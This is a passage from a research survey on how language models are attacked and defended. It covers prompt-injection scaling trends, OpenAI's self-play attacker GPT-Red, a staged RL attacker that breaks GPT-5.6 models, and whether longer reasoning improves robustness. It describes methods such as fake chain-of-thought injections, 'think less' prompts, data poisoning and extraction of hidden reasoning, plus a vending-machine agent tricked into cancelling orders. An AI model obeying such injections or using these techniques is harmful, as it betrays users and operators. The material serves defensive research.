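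*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite effect of size. It used comments planted in public discussions to make models favor one named thing over another. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

These models were small, and a general preference differs from a backdoor. A bias can affect many ordinary answers, so clean training has many chances to correct it. A backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears, which almost never happens in clean data. If this explains the two results, larger models may be better both at unlearning behavior that later training contradicts and at retaining behavior that later training never activates.

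## Training language models against automated attackers

Howe and colleagues trained small models against attacks that swap tokens. Developers of leading models also have to defend against attacks in ordinary language, written by people or by other language models. Training against these attacks takes a huge number of examples, and an automated attacker can write far more of them than human testers can. But the attacker has to be able to succeed against the model it is helping to train.

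### Attack success and the gap in capability

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested how good an attacker needs to be, using over 600 pairs of language models in which one attacked the other. The 29 targets ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The 22 attackers were all open models. Such models usually refuse to help with an attack, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on about 1,500 harmful examples to stop them refusing.

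Each attacker tried to get help with 50 harmful requests. It used PAIR, tree search, persuasion and Crescendo, which builds up to the request over several turns of conversation. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. More capable targets were harder to break, and success rates fell quickly once a target scored above the strongest attacker's score of about 62%.

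If an attacker scores *a* and its target scores *t*, the median curve for the success rate ρ is

$$\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=1.73\,\delta-0.79,\qquad \delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

When the attacker and target have the same score, the capability gap δ is zero and the formula gives a success rate of 31%. An attacker that scores 62% should succeed 68% of the time against a target that scores 40%, but only 9% of the time against one that scores 80%.

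A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models also closely matched the results for Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, which the fit had not included. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores implied, even for far stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median curve. They suspect the cause was Llama 2's tendency to refuse too much and, for Llama 3 8B, adversarial training. Safety training can evidently move a model far off the curve.

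Safety training may also explain part of the curve, because more capable targets are often newer and have probably had more of it, though developers rarely disclose how much. The 2025 competition with human attackers found only a weak relationship between capability and robustness. Its 13 models were all fairly strong, whereas Panfilov's team included some very weak ones, and a trend is easier to see over a wider range.

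### What the curve predicts for human attackers

Developers also employ people to attack their models before release, a practice called red-teaming. Panfilov's team treated a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The curve then gives a success rate of 49% against a model that scores 85%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. The team concludes that human red-teaming will become less effective once models surpass people in general ability.

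The direction of this forecast is plausible, but the numbers depend on small differences near the top of the test. Under the formula, raising a score from 95% to 98% widens the gap about as much as raising it from 72% to 87%, so a few flawed questions could change the prediction substantially. A multiple-choice score is also a poor measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences, including psychology, than with their scores in science and engineering, which may mean that persuasion matters. A fixed score also doesn't account for people learning from each successful attack and sharing what they find.

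Panfilov and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with automated attackers. If someone could train a weak model into a strong attacker, its general test score would no longer predict how well it attacks. They were less concerned about this because attackers trained against one model often did poorly against newer ones.

### One round of GPT-Red's training

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker that it had trained on a very large scale. GPT-Red is a language model that mainly writes prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). Some are indirect, and others come directly from a user who tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from the product's developer.

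GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train at the same time. Academic researchers had already tried this on a smaller scale. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that attackers and defenders trained separately overfit to each other's flaws, and they had a single model alternate between the two roles. OpenAI uses separate models for the two roles, which keeps GPT-Red's attacking skill out of OpenAI's products.

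Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program chooses a task, such as finding a document in a company's files, and a model to act as the defender.
2. It chooses where GPT-Red may insert text and what the attack should achieve, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
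4. Automatic checks test whether the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores both models.
7. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, updates the attacker and the defender.

Most of the tasks come from those OpenAI already uses to teach its models ordinary skills, including browsing, programming and handling email. This gives GPT-Red a wide range of realistic settings, and OpenAI can add more as its models learn to do new things.

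Under the usual rules, GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few unprotected files. Without the validity check, it could earn rewards by tampering with things a real attacker couldn't reach, and the defender would learn little that was useful. The threat model still gives GPT-Red an advantage, because it usually sees the user's latest message, while someone who plants text on a public web page rarely knows what the next user will ask.

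For prompt injections, GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender has to both ignore the attack and finish the user's task. If it only had to resist attacks, it could do well by ignoring everything it read or refusing to work.

The practice attempts in step 3 let GPT-Red use more inference-time compute, much as a human attacker spends longer on a difficult target. Wallace's team tested whether such practice helps, using a model with no special training as an attacker. The model succeeded more often when it revised its attacks in response to the defender than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and this advantage grew with the number of attempts.

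### Why GPT-Red faced many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. A defender trained only against that kind learns to resist little else. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some highly robust to different types of attack, so that GPT-Red had to look for each one's weaknesses. When they trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each defender.

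Tseng and colleagues had proposed training Go programs against a varied population of opponents. OpenAI instead used a single attacker and relied on varied defenders to make that attacker's output diverse.

In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker seems not to have forgotten old attacks while learning new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

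Wallace's team also trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when trained against the attacker that learned. This is the best evidence that training the attacker helps the defender, because the experiment compares attackers rather than product generations.

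GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning of a recent production GPT-5 model, making it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI has not published the amount in FLOP, so nobody can compare it with the offense-defense slope that Howe and colleagues measured in much smaller models.

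### What the training did for GPT-5.6

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a copy of the late-2025 prompt-injection competition, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). Some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from testing attacks on the defending model first. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could query the defending model.

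GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report several tests of the result:

- In a new exercise based on the competition, GPT-Red's average success rate per attempt was below 4%, lower than for any earlier model tested.
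- On sets of attacks, tasks and domains that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks.
- Its resistance to "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own reasoning, was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.
- It resisted all the human-written attacks from the original competition, apart from one apparent success that turned out to be a grading error.

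The second result is the least favorable and probably the most informative. OpenAI sorted some of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded all agentic programming attacks from the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the held-out attacks, which shows that the training carried over to new cases, but an attacker who could find such attacks would still succeed often. The perfect score on human attacks is weaker evidence, because people wrote those attacks for older models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6.

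A model can also look robust because it refuses more or does less. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities and also tested for unnecessary refusals.

The improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 can't all be credited to GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 is also more capable and OpenAI had trained several intermediate models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The jailbreak results help separate the effect of capability from that of training against attacks. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks, and image-based attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship version resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. If general capability were the main cause of the gains against prompt injection, jailbreak resistance should have improved too. OpenAI calls its jailbreak test directional rather than definitive, so this is only moderate evidence, but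 it fits the weak form of the scaling hypothesis.

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* adds that a success rate of about 3.8% per attempt lets many attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. But OpenAI's tests exclude the other safeguards around its products, so the rate against a deployed product should be lower.

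### A small attacker trained in stages

In September 2026, Yin, Jin and colleagues, in *Climbing the Hill*, used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to attack the same family of models. They had only black-box access to OpenAI's models.

Their attacker also learned by reinforcement learning, which runs into a problem when the target is very robust. For each task, the attacker writes a group of *K* injections, and the training algorithm compares those that worked with those that didn't. If each injection has a probability *s* of succeeding, the chance that the group contains both kinds is

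$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

When *s* is almost zero, so is this chance. Every injection fails and earns the same reward, so the attacker has no success to learn from. Attackers trained directly against GPT-5.6 with two leading methods had a success rate of 0%.

Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust targets, keeping the tasks and the training algorithm the same. Before each stage, they tested whether the attacker could sometimes beat the next target. They used AgentDyn, a set of 560 attack cases in which an agent manages code, shops online or handles everyday tasks. The table shows success rates over all the cases. Luna and Terra are the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6.

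| Final target | Earlier targets in training | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | None | 0% | 0% |
| Luna | GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Luna | GPT-5-nano | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra | None | 0% | 0% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The attacker trained through all three stages also did better against Luna, succeeding within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases.

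The choice of intermediate target mattered a great deal. GPT-4o-mini was easy to beat, but the methods that beat it almost never worked on Luna. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 of its trial attempts against Terra. After training on Luna, it succeeded against Terra in 1.9% of attempts and on 6.1% of tasks, or about 11 of 180. The attacker was still almost useless at that rate, but it succeeded often enough for further training to build on.

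Yin's team trained the attacker on the programming cases and also included them in the test, which helps the attacker somewhat. Against Terra, it succeeded within ten attempts in 58.3% of those cases, 45.0% of everyday tasks and 31.7% of shopping tasks. It also worked on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark that it never trained on. Its success rate there was 29.9% against Terra, and the version trained only as far as Luna had a success rate of 72.5% against Luna.

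These results raise concerns about safety tests as well as about GPT-5.6. A tester who tried only direct training would have recorded 0% and might have concluded that the models were secure. The original Go adversary also stalled for a long time before its breakthrough.

### The same models under both attackers

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and OpenAI's paper and Yin's use the name for different ones. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model that performs close to GPT-5.5, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. The OpenAI paper, by Wallace's team, doesn't specify which model it means, but OpenAI's announcement names Sol, and Sol's later score matches the paper's figure of under 4%. Comparing that figure with Yin's results for Luna and Terra would therefore mean comparing different models.

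OpenAI added GPT-Red results for all three versions to the system card in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates for indirect injections. The table lists them beside those of Yin's final attacker.

| Version | GPT-Red, per attempt | Yin's attacker, per attempt | Yin's attacker, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
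| Sol | 3.77% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% | 93.8% |

The difference between one attempt and ten doesn't explain the gap. If GPT-Red's attempts were independent, an average success rate of 2.94% would give at most a 26% chance of success within ten attempts, far below 93.8%. For Terra, the same calculation gives at most 29%, compared with 45.0%.

Differences between the tests explain some of it. OpenAI divides successful attacks by all queries to the defender, so GPT-Red's exploratory attempts lower its score. In the competition that OpenAI copied, attacks usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer, while AgentDyn only requires the agent to carry out the attacker's task. Some of those tasks are fairly harmless, such as posting praise for another software project, and a model may be less wary of them than of a request to leak a password.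 Yin's team also ran the models at medium reasoning, but a higher setting reduced the success rate against Terra only from 45.0% to 43.6%.

The most important difference is probably in how the attackers were trained. GPT-5.6 learned from GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then attacked it without further training. GPT-Red could revise an attack after seeing the model's response, but its general strategies were the ones GPT-5.6 had learned to resist. Yin's attacker trained against Luna and Terra themselves, which makes its attack more fully adaptive. KataGo's defenses also failed against retrained attackers. Confirming this explanation would require running both attackers on the same tasks, which outsiders can't do because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

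The three models also differ much more in robustness than GPT-Red's results suggest. GPT-Red's success rate was slightly lower on Luna than on Sol, but Yin's attacker broke Luna far more easily than the other two models. One possible reason is that all three learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks about equally well, but the more capable ones generalized better to unfamiliar attacks. Howe and colleagues found a similar advantage for larger models when they moved an attack string slightly.

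The researchers couldn't afford to train their attacker against Sol, so Sol's low figure in Yin's test is not a fair measure of its robustness. The attacker reached 7.3% using only what it had learned from the other two models. On the programming cases, it succeeded against Sol within ten attempts 16.7% of the time. Against Terra, it succeeded on the same cases only 6.1% of the time before it trained on Terra, and 58.3% afterward. Yin and colleagues think another stage of training could work on Sol too, but nobody has reported trying it.

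### What a trained attacker does to the capability gap

The attacker's results before training agree with Panfilov's finding. The original Qwen3-4B, which is far less capable than GPT-5.6, never succeeded against Luna or Terra on AgentDojo. If an attacker scored 70% on MMLU-Pro and its target 90%, Panfilov's curve would predict a success rate of about 4%. That curve describes jailbreaks with up to 25 attempts, so it is only a rough guide to prompt injection.

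Training changed the outcome without making the attacker much more capable in general. It still had 4 billion parameters, and practice at writing injections would hardly improve its answers to academic questions. The capability gap therefore predicts how well a model attacks when it is only given instructions, but predicts this much less well when the model has been trained to attack. Panfilov and colleagues had described this exception.

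Their reason for discounting it has also become less convincing, because Yin's attacker transferred well to models it had never trained against. It succeeded within ten attempts in 21.8% of cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 35.5% against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and 95.4% against DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also succeeded in 87.1% of cases against a Qwen model that its developers had trained specifically to resist adaptive prompt injections.

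A more capable attacker may still need less training or find attacks that a small one can't. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easier ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones. OpenAI did not test a small model trained the same way, so it is unclear how much GPT-Red gained from starting as a highly capable model.

The target's capability may also matter more than the attacker's. Terra, the more capable target, was much harder to break than Luna even after the attacker had trained on both. But two targets are too few to tell whether capability or a difference in safety training was responsible.

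A family of related models can also help an attacker. Luna was weak enough for an attacker to learn from, and similar enough to Terra that what the attacker learned also worked on Terra. A developer that releases a cheaper, less robust version of its best model may therefore be helping attackers break the best one, so it would make sense to protect the cheaper version more heavily than its own risks require.

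### GPT-6 and repeated retraining

Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which more robust models give attackers better practice, and better attackers make the next models more robust. OpenAI's later releases give this some support. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card OpenAI published in October, reports that the company again used GPT-Red for testing. According to Bao Yilong's Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* (2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. Both also resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested, after OpenAI had updated its safety training data. GPT-Red had received less training in some areas, including jailbreaks.

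The score for GPT-6 Luna implies that about 4% of attacks succeeded. Yin's attacker, which had never trained against GPT-6 Luna, succeeded in 21.4% of single attempts and in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. The paper appeared before the October update, so the two results may describe different versions of the model, and the tests also differ in the ways described above. Even so, a model trained to resist one strong attacker again looked much less robust against another.

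Training the attacker further would probably raise that success rate. When Yin's team gave their attacker one more stage of training against Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The retrained attacker also succeeded in 73.9% of cases against Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version that Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

Yin and colleagues suggest that developers add attackers like theirs to adversarial training, and a 4-billion-parameter attacker should take far less compute to run than GPT-Red. As defenders improve, an attacker may stop finding successful attacks, leaving the defender with nothing new to learn from. Training in stages could keep both improving. GPT-Red's mixture of older and newer defenders may already help by including some that it can still beat. Nobody has yet published a test in which a leading model trains against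 several independently developed attackers and then faces a new one.

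## Letting a model reason longer before it answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. The model uses this extra inference-time compute after an attack has arrived, whereas developers have to do adversarial training before release, without knowing which attacks will come. With more steps, a model can separate the text of a web page from the user's request, work out which to obey, and check its draft answer against that rule, even if its training never included the attack.

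Extra computation at decision time doesn't always protect a model from attack. Deeper search, for example, didn't stop cyclic attacks on KataGo. But a language model, unlike KataGo, usually has a rule in plain language that it can reread.

### OpenAI's tests with clear rules

Zaremba and colleagues tested this idea on o1-preview and o1-mini, mostly using tasks with unambiguous answers. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers and then solve a problem such as 72 × 77. The attacker could write almost anything between the markers, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7.

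One attack put many worked examples in the prompt, all ending in the attacker's answer. Another used a language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. It sometimes argued that "ignore" had a new meaning, and once it counted from 1 to 41, which made 42 the natural next number. The strongest attack, which needed white-box access, replaced words with "soft tokens", arbitrary vectors that the attacker adjusts by gradient descent.

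The researchers plotted the attack success rate as heat maps, with the model's reasoning compute on one axis and the attacker's effort on the other. Success rose with the attacker's effort. When they held that effort fixed and let the model reason for longer, success usually fell toward zero. Sometimes it rose first, because a model needs to do some reasoning to follow the attacker's instruction to multiply its answer by 7.

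The pattern also held for a simple browsing task. The model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings.

Soft tokens were harder to resist. Without restrictions, attacks using only a few of them succeeded almost every time, partly because the optimization inflated the vectors to more than 1,000 times their normal size. When the researchers capped the size, longer reasoning helped on nearly every task, but attacks with enough soft tokens still succeeded at the longest reasoning tested.

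Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

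Longer reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding an attack but did not come close to preventing one. The averages are also noisy because each reasoning level had only 20 successes. If attempts were independent, the gap between the lowest and highest levels would be about twice its standard error, and the differences among the middle levels would be indistinguishable from noise.

### Requests that the rules don't settle

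Longer reasoning helped much less against attempts to get harmful information. The attacking language model could rewrite a harmful request in any way, and at every level of reasoning it succeeded within a few attempts.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the scoring more than the model. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question that OpenAI's policies allow. For example, a request for help with plagiarism became a question about how people had plagiarized in the past. The model described copying without attribution, and the automatic grader counted this as a failure, though the researchers saw nothing illicit in it.

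That explanation fits their examples, but it is a little too convenient as a general rule, because anyone could call a task ambiguous whenever reasoning fails to help. A better test used 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies and 35 published jailbreaks. For each request, the researchers averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the answers, which came from three or four jailbreaks. Robustness by this measure rose almost steadily as the model reasoned longer. So longer reasoning helps with some harmful requests, at least when the jailbreaks are fixed in advance.

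The researchers compare a reasoning model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly, but doesn't repair a law with gaps in it. They list four things that a model needs in order to respond safely:

- It has to separate instructions from other material.
- Someone has to have written adequate rules.
- The model has to know those rules.
- It has to apply them to unfamiliar cases.

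Their experiments support a benefit only for the last of these.

### Making a model think too little, or about the wrong thing

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker can try to make the model reason less. Zaremba's team found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, and combined it with 64 worked examples of the attacker's goal. On many tasks, this "think less" attack worked better than the same attack without the prompt. It was less effective against o1-preview, though other wording might have worked better. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning.

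They also found that attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% than when its length was typical, at every requested level except the lowest. The researchers call this "nerd sniping", after the way a puzzle can distract a clever person, and suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. The comparison doesn't establish that the loops are the cause, since a confusing attack might both lengthen the reasoning and succeed for other reasons.

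A later study gives better evidence that attackers can exploit long reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), researchers led models through a long stretch of harmless reasoning and put the harmful request at the end. The attack success rate was 27% with minimal reasoning, 51% at the natural length, and at least 80% with extended reasoning. This trend appears to be the reverse of OpenAI's result, but here the attacker chose what the model reasoned about, and reasoning about a puzzle doesn't help a model check a request against its rules.

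Other attacks change how long a model reasons. *BadThink* (2025) used a trigger to make models reason for more than twice their usual length, which wastes the operator's compute. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model stop reasoning, so that the application using it no longer works.

An attacker can also plant text that imitates a model's own reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) found that this attack worked on agents up to 50% of the time when the text matched the particular model's style, while ordinary injections never worked. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all such imitations after it was trained against GPT-Red, so adversarial training seems to reduce this weakness.

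Longer reasoning also does little to correct faults that an attacker planted during training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a model that had learned from poisoned data to insert advertisements did so about 80% of the time, however long it reasoned. When the planted fault was a mistaken concept, reasoning for 2,048 tokens instead of 512 cut the attack's success by 12%, but the mistake returned beyond 4,096 tokens.

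### When attackers can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides the raw reasoning of its models, but many open models show theirs. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI had said little about how it lengthened the reasoning, so the researchers used a simple public method called budget forcing. If a model reaches the limit on reasoning length, the program ends the reasoning and prompts it for a final answer. If the model stops early, the program adds the word "Wait" and the model continues.

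When only the final answer counted, the results resembled OpenAI's. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The model's success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt explicitly told the model what to protect or ignore. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

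The trend reversed when the researchers scored the reasoning instead of the answer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of prompt-injection cases with clean reasoning fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. A model might write out a secret while reminding itself not to reveal it, which would expose the secret in the reasoning even if the final answer withheld it.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple probability argument. If each step has an independent probability *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of *n* steps does so is

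$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the chance of a leak, *p*, is one in ten thousand per token. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The model can't take back anything the attacker has already read, so a longer visible chain of reasoning can only add to the risk.

The formula explains the direction of the trend but overestimates its size. A 10% failure rate after 100 tokens would imply 88% after 2,000 and nearly 100% after 16,000. The measured failure rate rose more slowly, probably because some prompts are much riskier than others and the risk varies along the chain of reasoning.

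The outcomes of repeated attacks are not independent either. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, with extended thinking and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

How much visible failures matter depends on what the attacker wants. A leaked password is harmful, and so are dangerous instructions that appear only in the reasoning. The attacks in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) aimed to put such instructions in the reasoning without changing the final answer, and they succeeded 83.6% of the time on average. But someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants the model to act on them. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a model that considers the planted instructions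 and then ignores them has done little harm.

Hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection, because attackers can still extract it. In a public competition, they extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models also use tools while they reason, so a mistake can have consequences before the model answers. Wu's team simulated this by telling open models that they could call external programs while reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87%. These models had no real tools, so the result only suggests what might happen with models that do.

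### Images that a model misreads

OpenAI's results were weakest on images. OpenAI asked a version of o1 with image input to classify 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool different models. More reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%, where it leveled off.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, from October 2025, offers an explanation called the "robustness from inference compute hypothesis" (RICH). It holds that extra inference-time compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can only apply a rule to an input it understands at least roughly. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most from extra compute.

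In one example of how this might work, the researchers attacked a picture of an American coot, a black water bird, and had three vision-language models describe it. They gave each description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to name the subject without seeing the picture. LLaVA, which had no adversarial training, described an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2, a version of LLaVA with extensive adversarial training, described a black bird that was possibly a duck. Given this description, Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

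The main experiment measured how many steps a PGD attack needed to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, color or texture. The researchers scaled inference-time compute very crudely, by adding a sentence that described the object correctly and repeating it up to five times. FARE is a third version of LLaVA, with light adversarial training of the part that processes images. Each limit is the largest change the attack can make to any color value.

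| Model | Limit 16/255, no sentence | Limit 16/255, five copies | Limit 64/255, no sentence | Limit 64/255, five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.7 steps | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | not broken in 100 | not broken in 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, since Delta2 gained most and FARE gained more when the attack stayed closer to the small changes FARE was trained on. But repeating a true sentence isn't the same as reasoning. For Delta2, the first copy also provided most of the benefit, raising the number of steps to 50.8, and the further rise to 63.2 is not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages.

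The researchers also returned to the 200 photographs from OpenAI's test and asked models to describe each image before classifying it. This raised accuracy on the attacked images by 6.5 percentage points for LLaVA, 9.5 for FARE and 11 for Delta2. The paper reports only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the difference between LLaVA's gain and FARE's is six photographs, which is weak evidence on its own.

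Large size didn't make up for a lack of adversarial training. Qwen-2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, correctly classified 57% of the clean photographs but 13% of the attacked ones. When it described the attacked photographs before classifying them, its accuracy rose to 18%. The same step raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 90 billion parameters from 27% to 27.5%.

The most direct test used InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning barely improved its robustness until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images, after which reasoning helped significantly. However, some versions trained with more weight on robustness gained little from longer reasoning, perhaps because training had already captured most of the available benefit. More robust models therefore tend to gain more from reasoning, but with diminishing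 returns at some point.

This implies that developers can't use longer reasoning as a substitute for making a model read its input robustly. Most of these models were small, and nobody has published a similar experiment on a leading model.

### Reasoning effort in newer models

Measurements from 2026 are as mixed as the earlier ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports the result most favorable to longer reasoning. It scattered the parts of a harmful request through a prompt so that the model had to piece them together. With 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b responded safely 7% of the time at low reasoning effort, 60% at medium and 76% at high. Most of the improvement came from recognizing the harm, which the model failed to do in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high.

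Longer reasoning is unusually well suited to countering this attack, because the model can't recognize the danger until it has worked something out. Without the surrounding text, the share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high.

Reasoning may not help when a model only has to detect an attack. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) had models label prompts as attacks or not, and every model did slightly or substantially better without reasoning. The test limited Gemini and Claude to 1,024 reasoning tokens and set GPT models to low effort, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from longer reasoning.

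Anthropic's tests of agents also show no consistent advantage from extended thinking. In *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of those tests, extended thinking lowered the success rate of single attacks on computer-operating agents from 14.4% to 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but for Claude Mythos Preview the rate was 0.39% without it and 0.43% with it. VentureBeat reports that in a browser test of Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it.

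The differences between models are far larger. In the same browser test, with thinking on and safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. These models differ in both capability and training, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it shows that something other than the thinking setting accounts for most of the gap. The results of Yin's trained attacker support this, since extra reasoning barely protected GPT-5.6 Terra.

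### Whether reasoning creates robustness or uses it

OpenAI's arithmetic and browsing results are some of the best evidence for the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. A general ability improved robustness to several attacks at once that the models had not been trained on, which larger pretraining runs have rarely done.

But the models could already tell the marked text from the instruction around it, and for harmful requests they relied on policies learned in safety training. Where a model lacked that foundation, as with the attacked photographs, longer reasoning achieved little. The evidence therefore suggests that inference-time compute mainly helps a model use robustness it gained in training, including ordinary training in following instructions.

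Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) show in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* that a model's resistance to attack can depend heavily on what happens before it starts reasoning. They tested five open reasoning models. Attackers trained against each undefended model succeeded almost every time, so the models' ability to reason had not protected them.

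The defense was a small amount of extra training on pairs of prompts, one plain and one rewritten as an attack. The training pushed the model's internal activations on the rewritten prompt toward those on the plain one, but only at the last few tokens before the model begins to reason, typically about six. A disguised harmful request should then affect the model much as an open one does, and the model already tends to refuse open ones.

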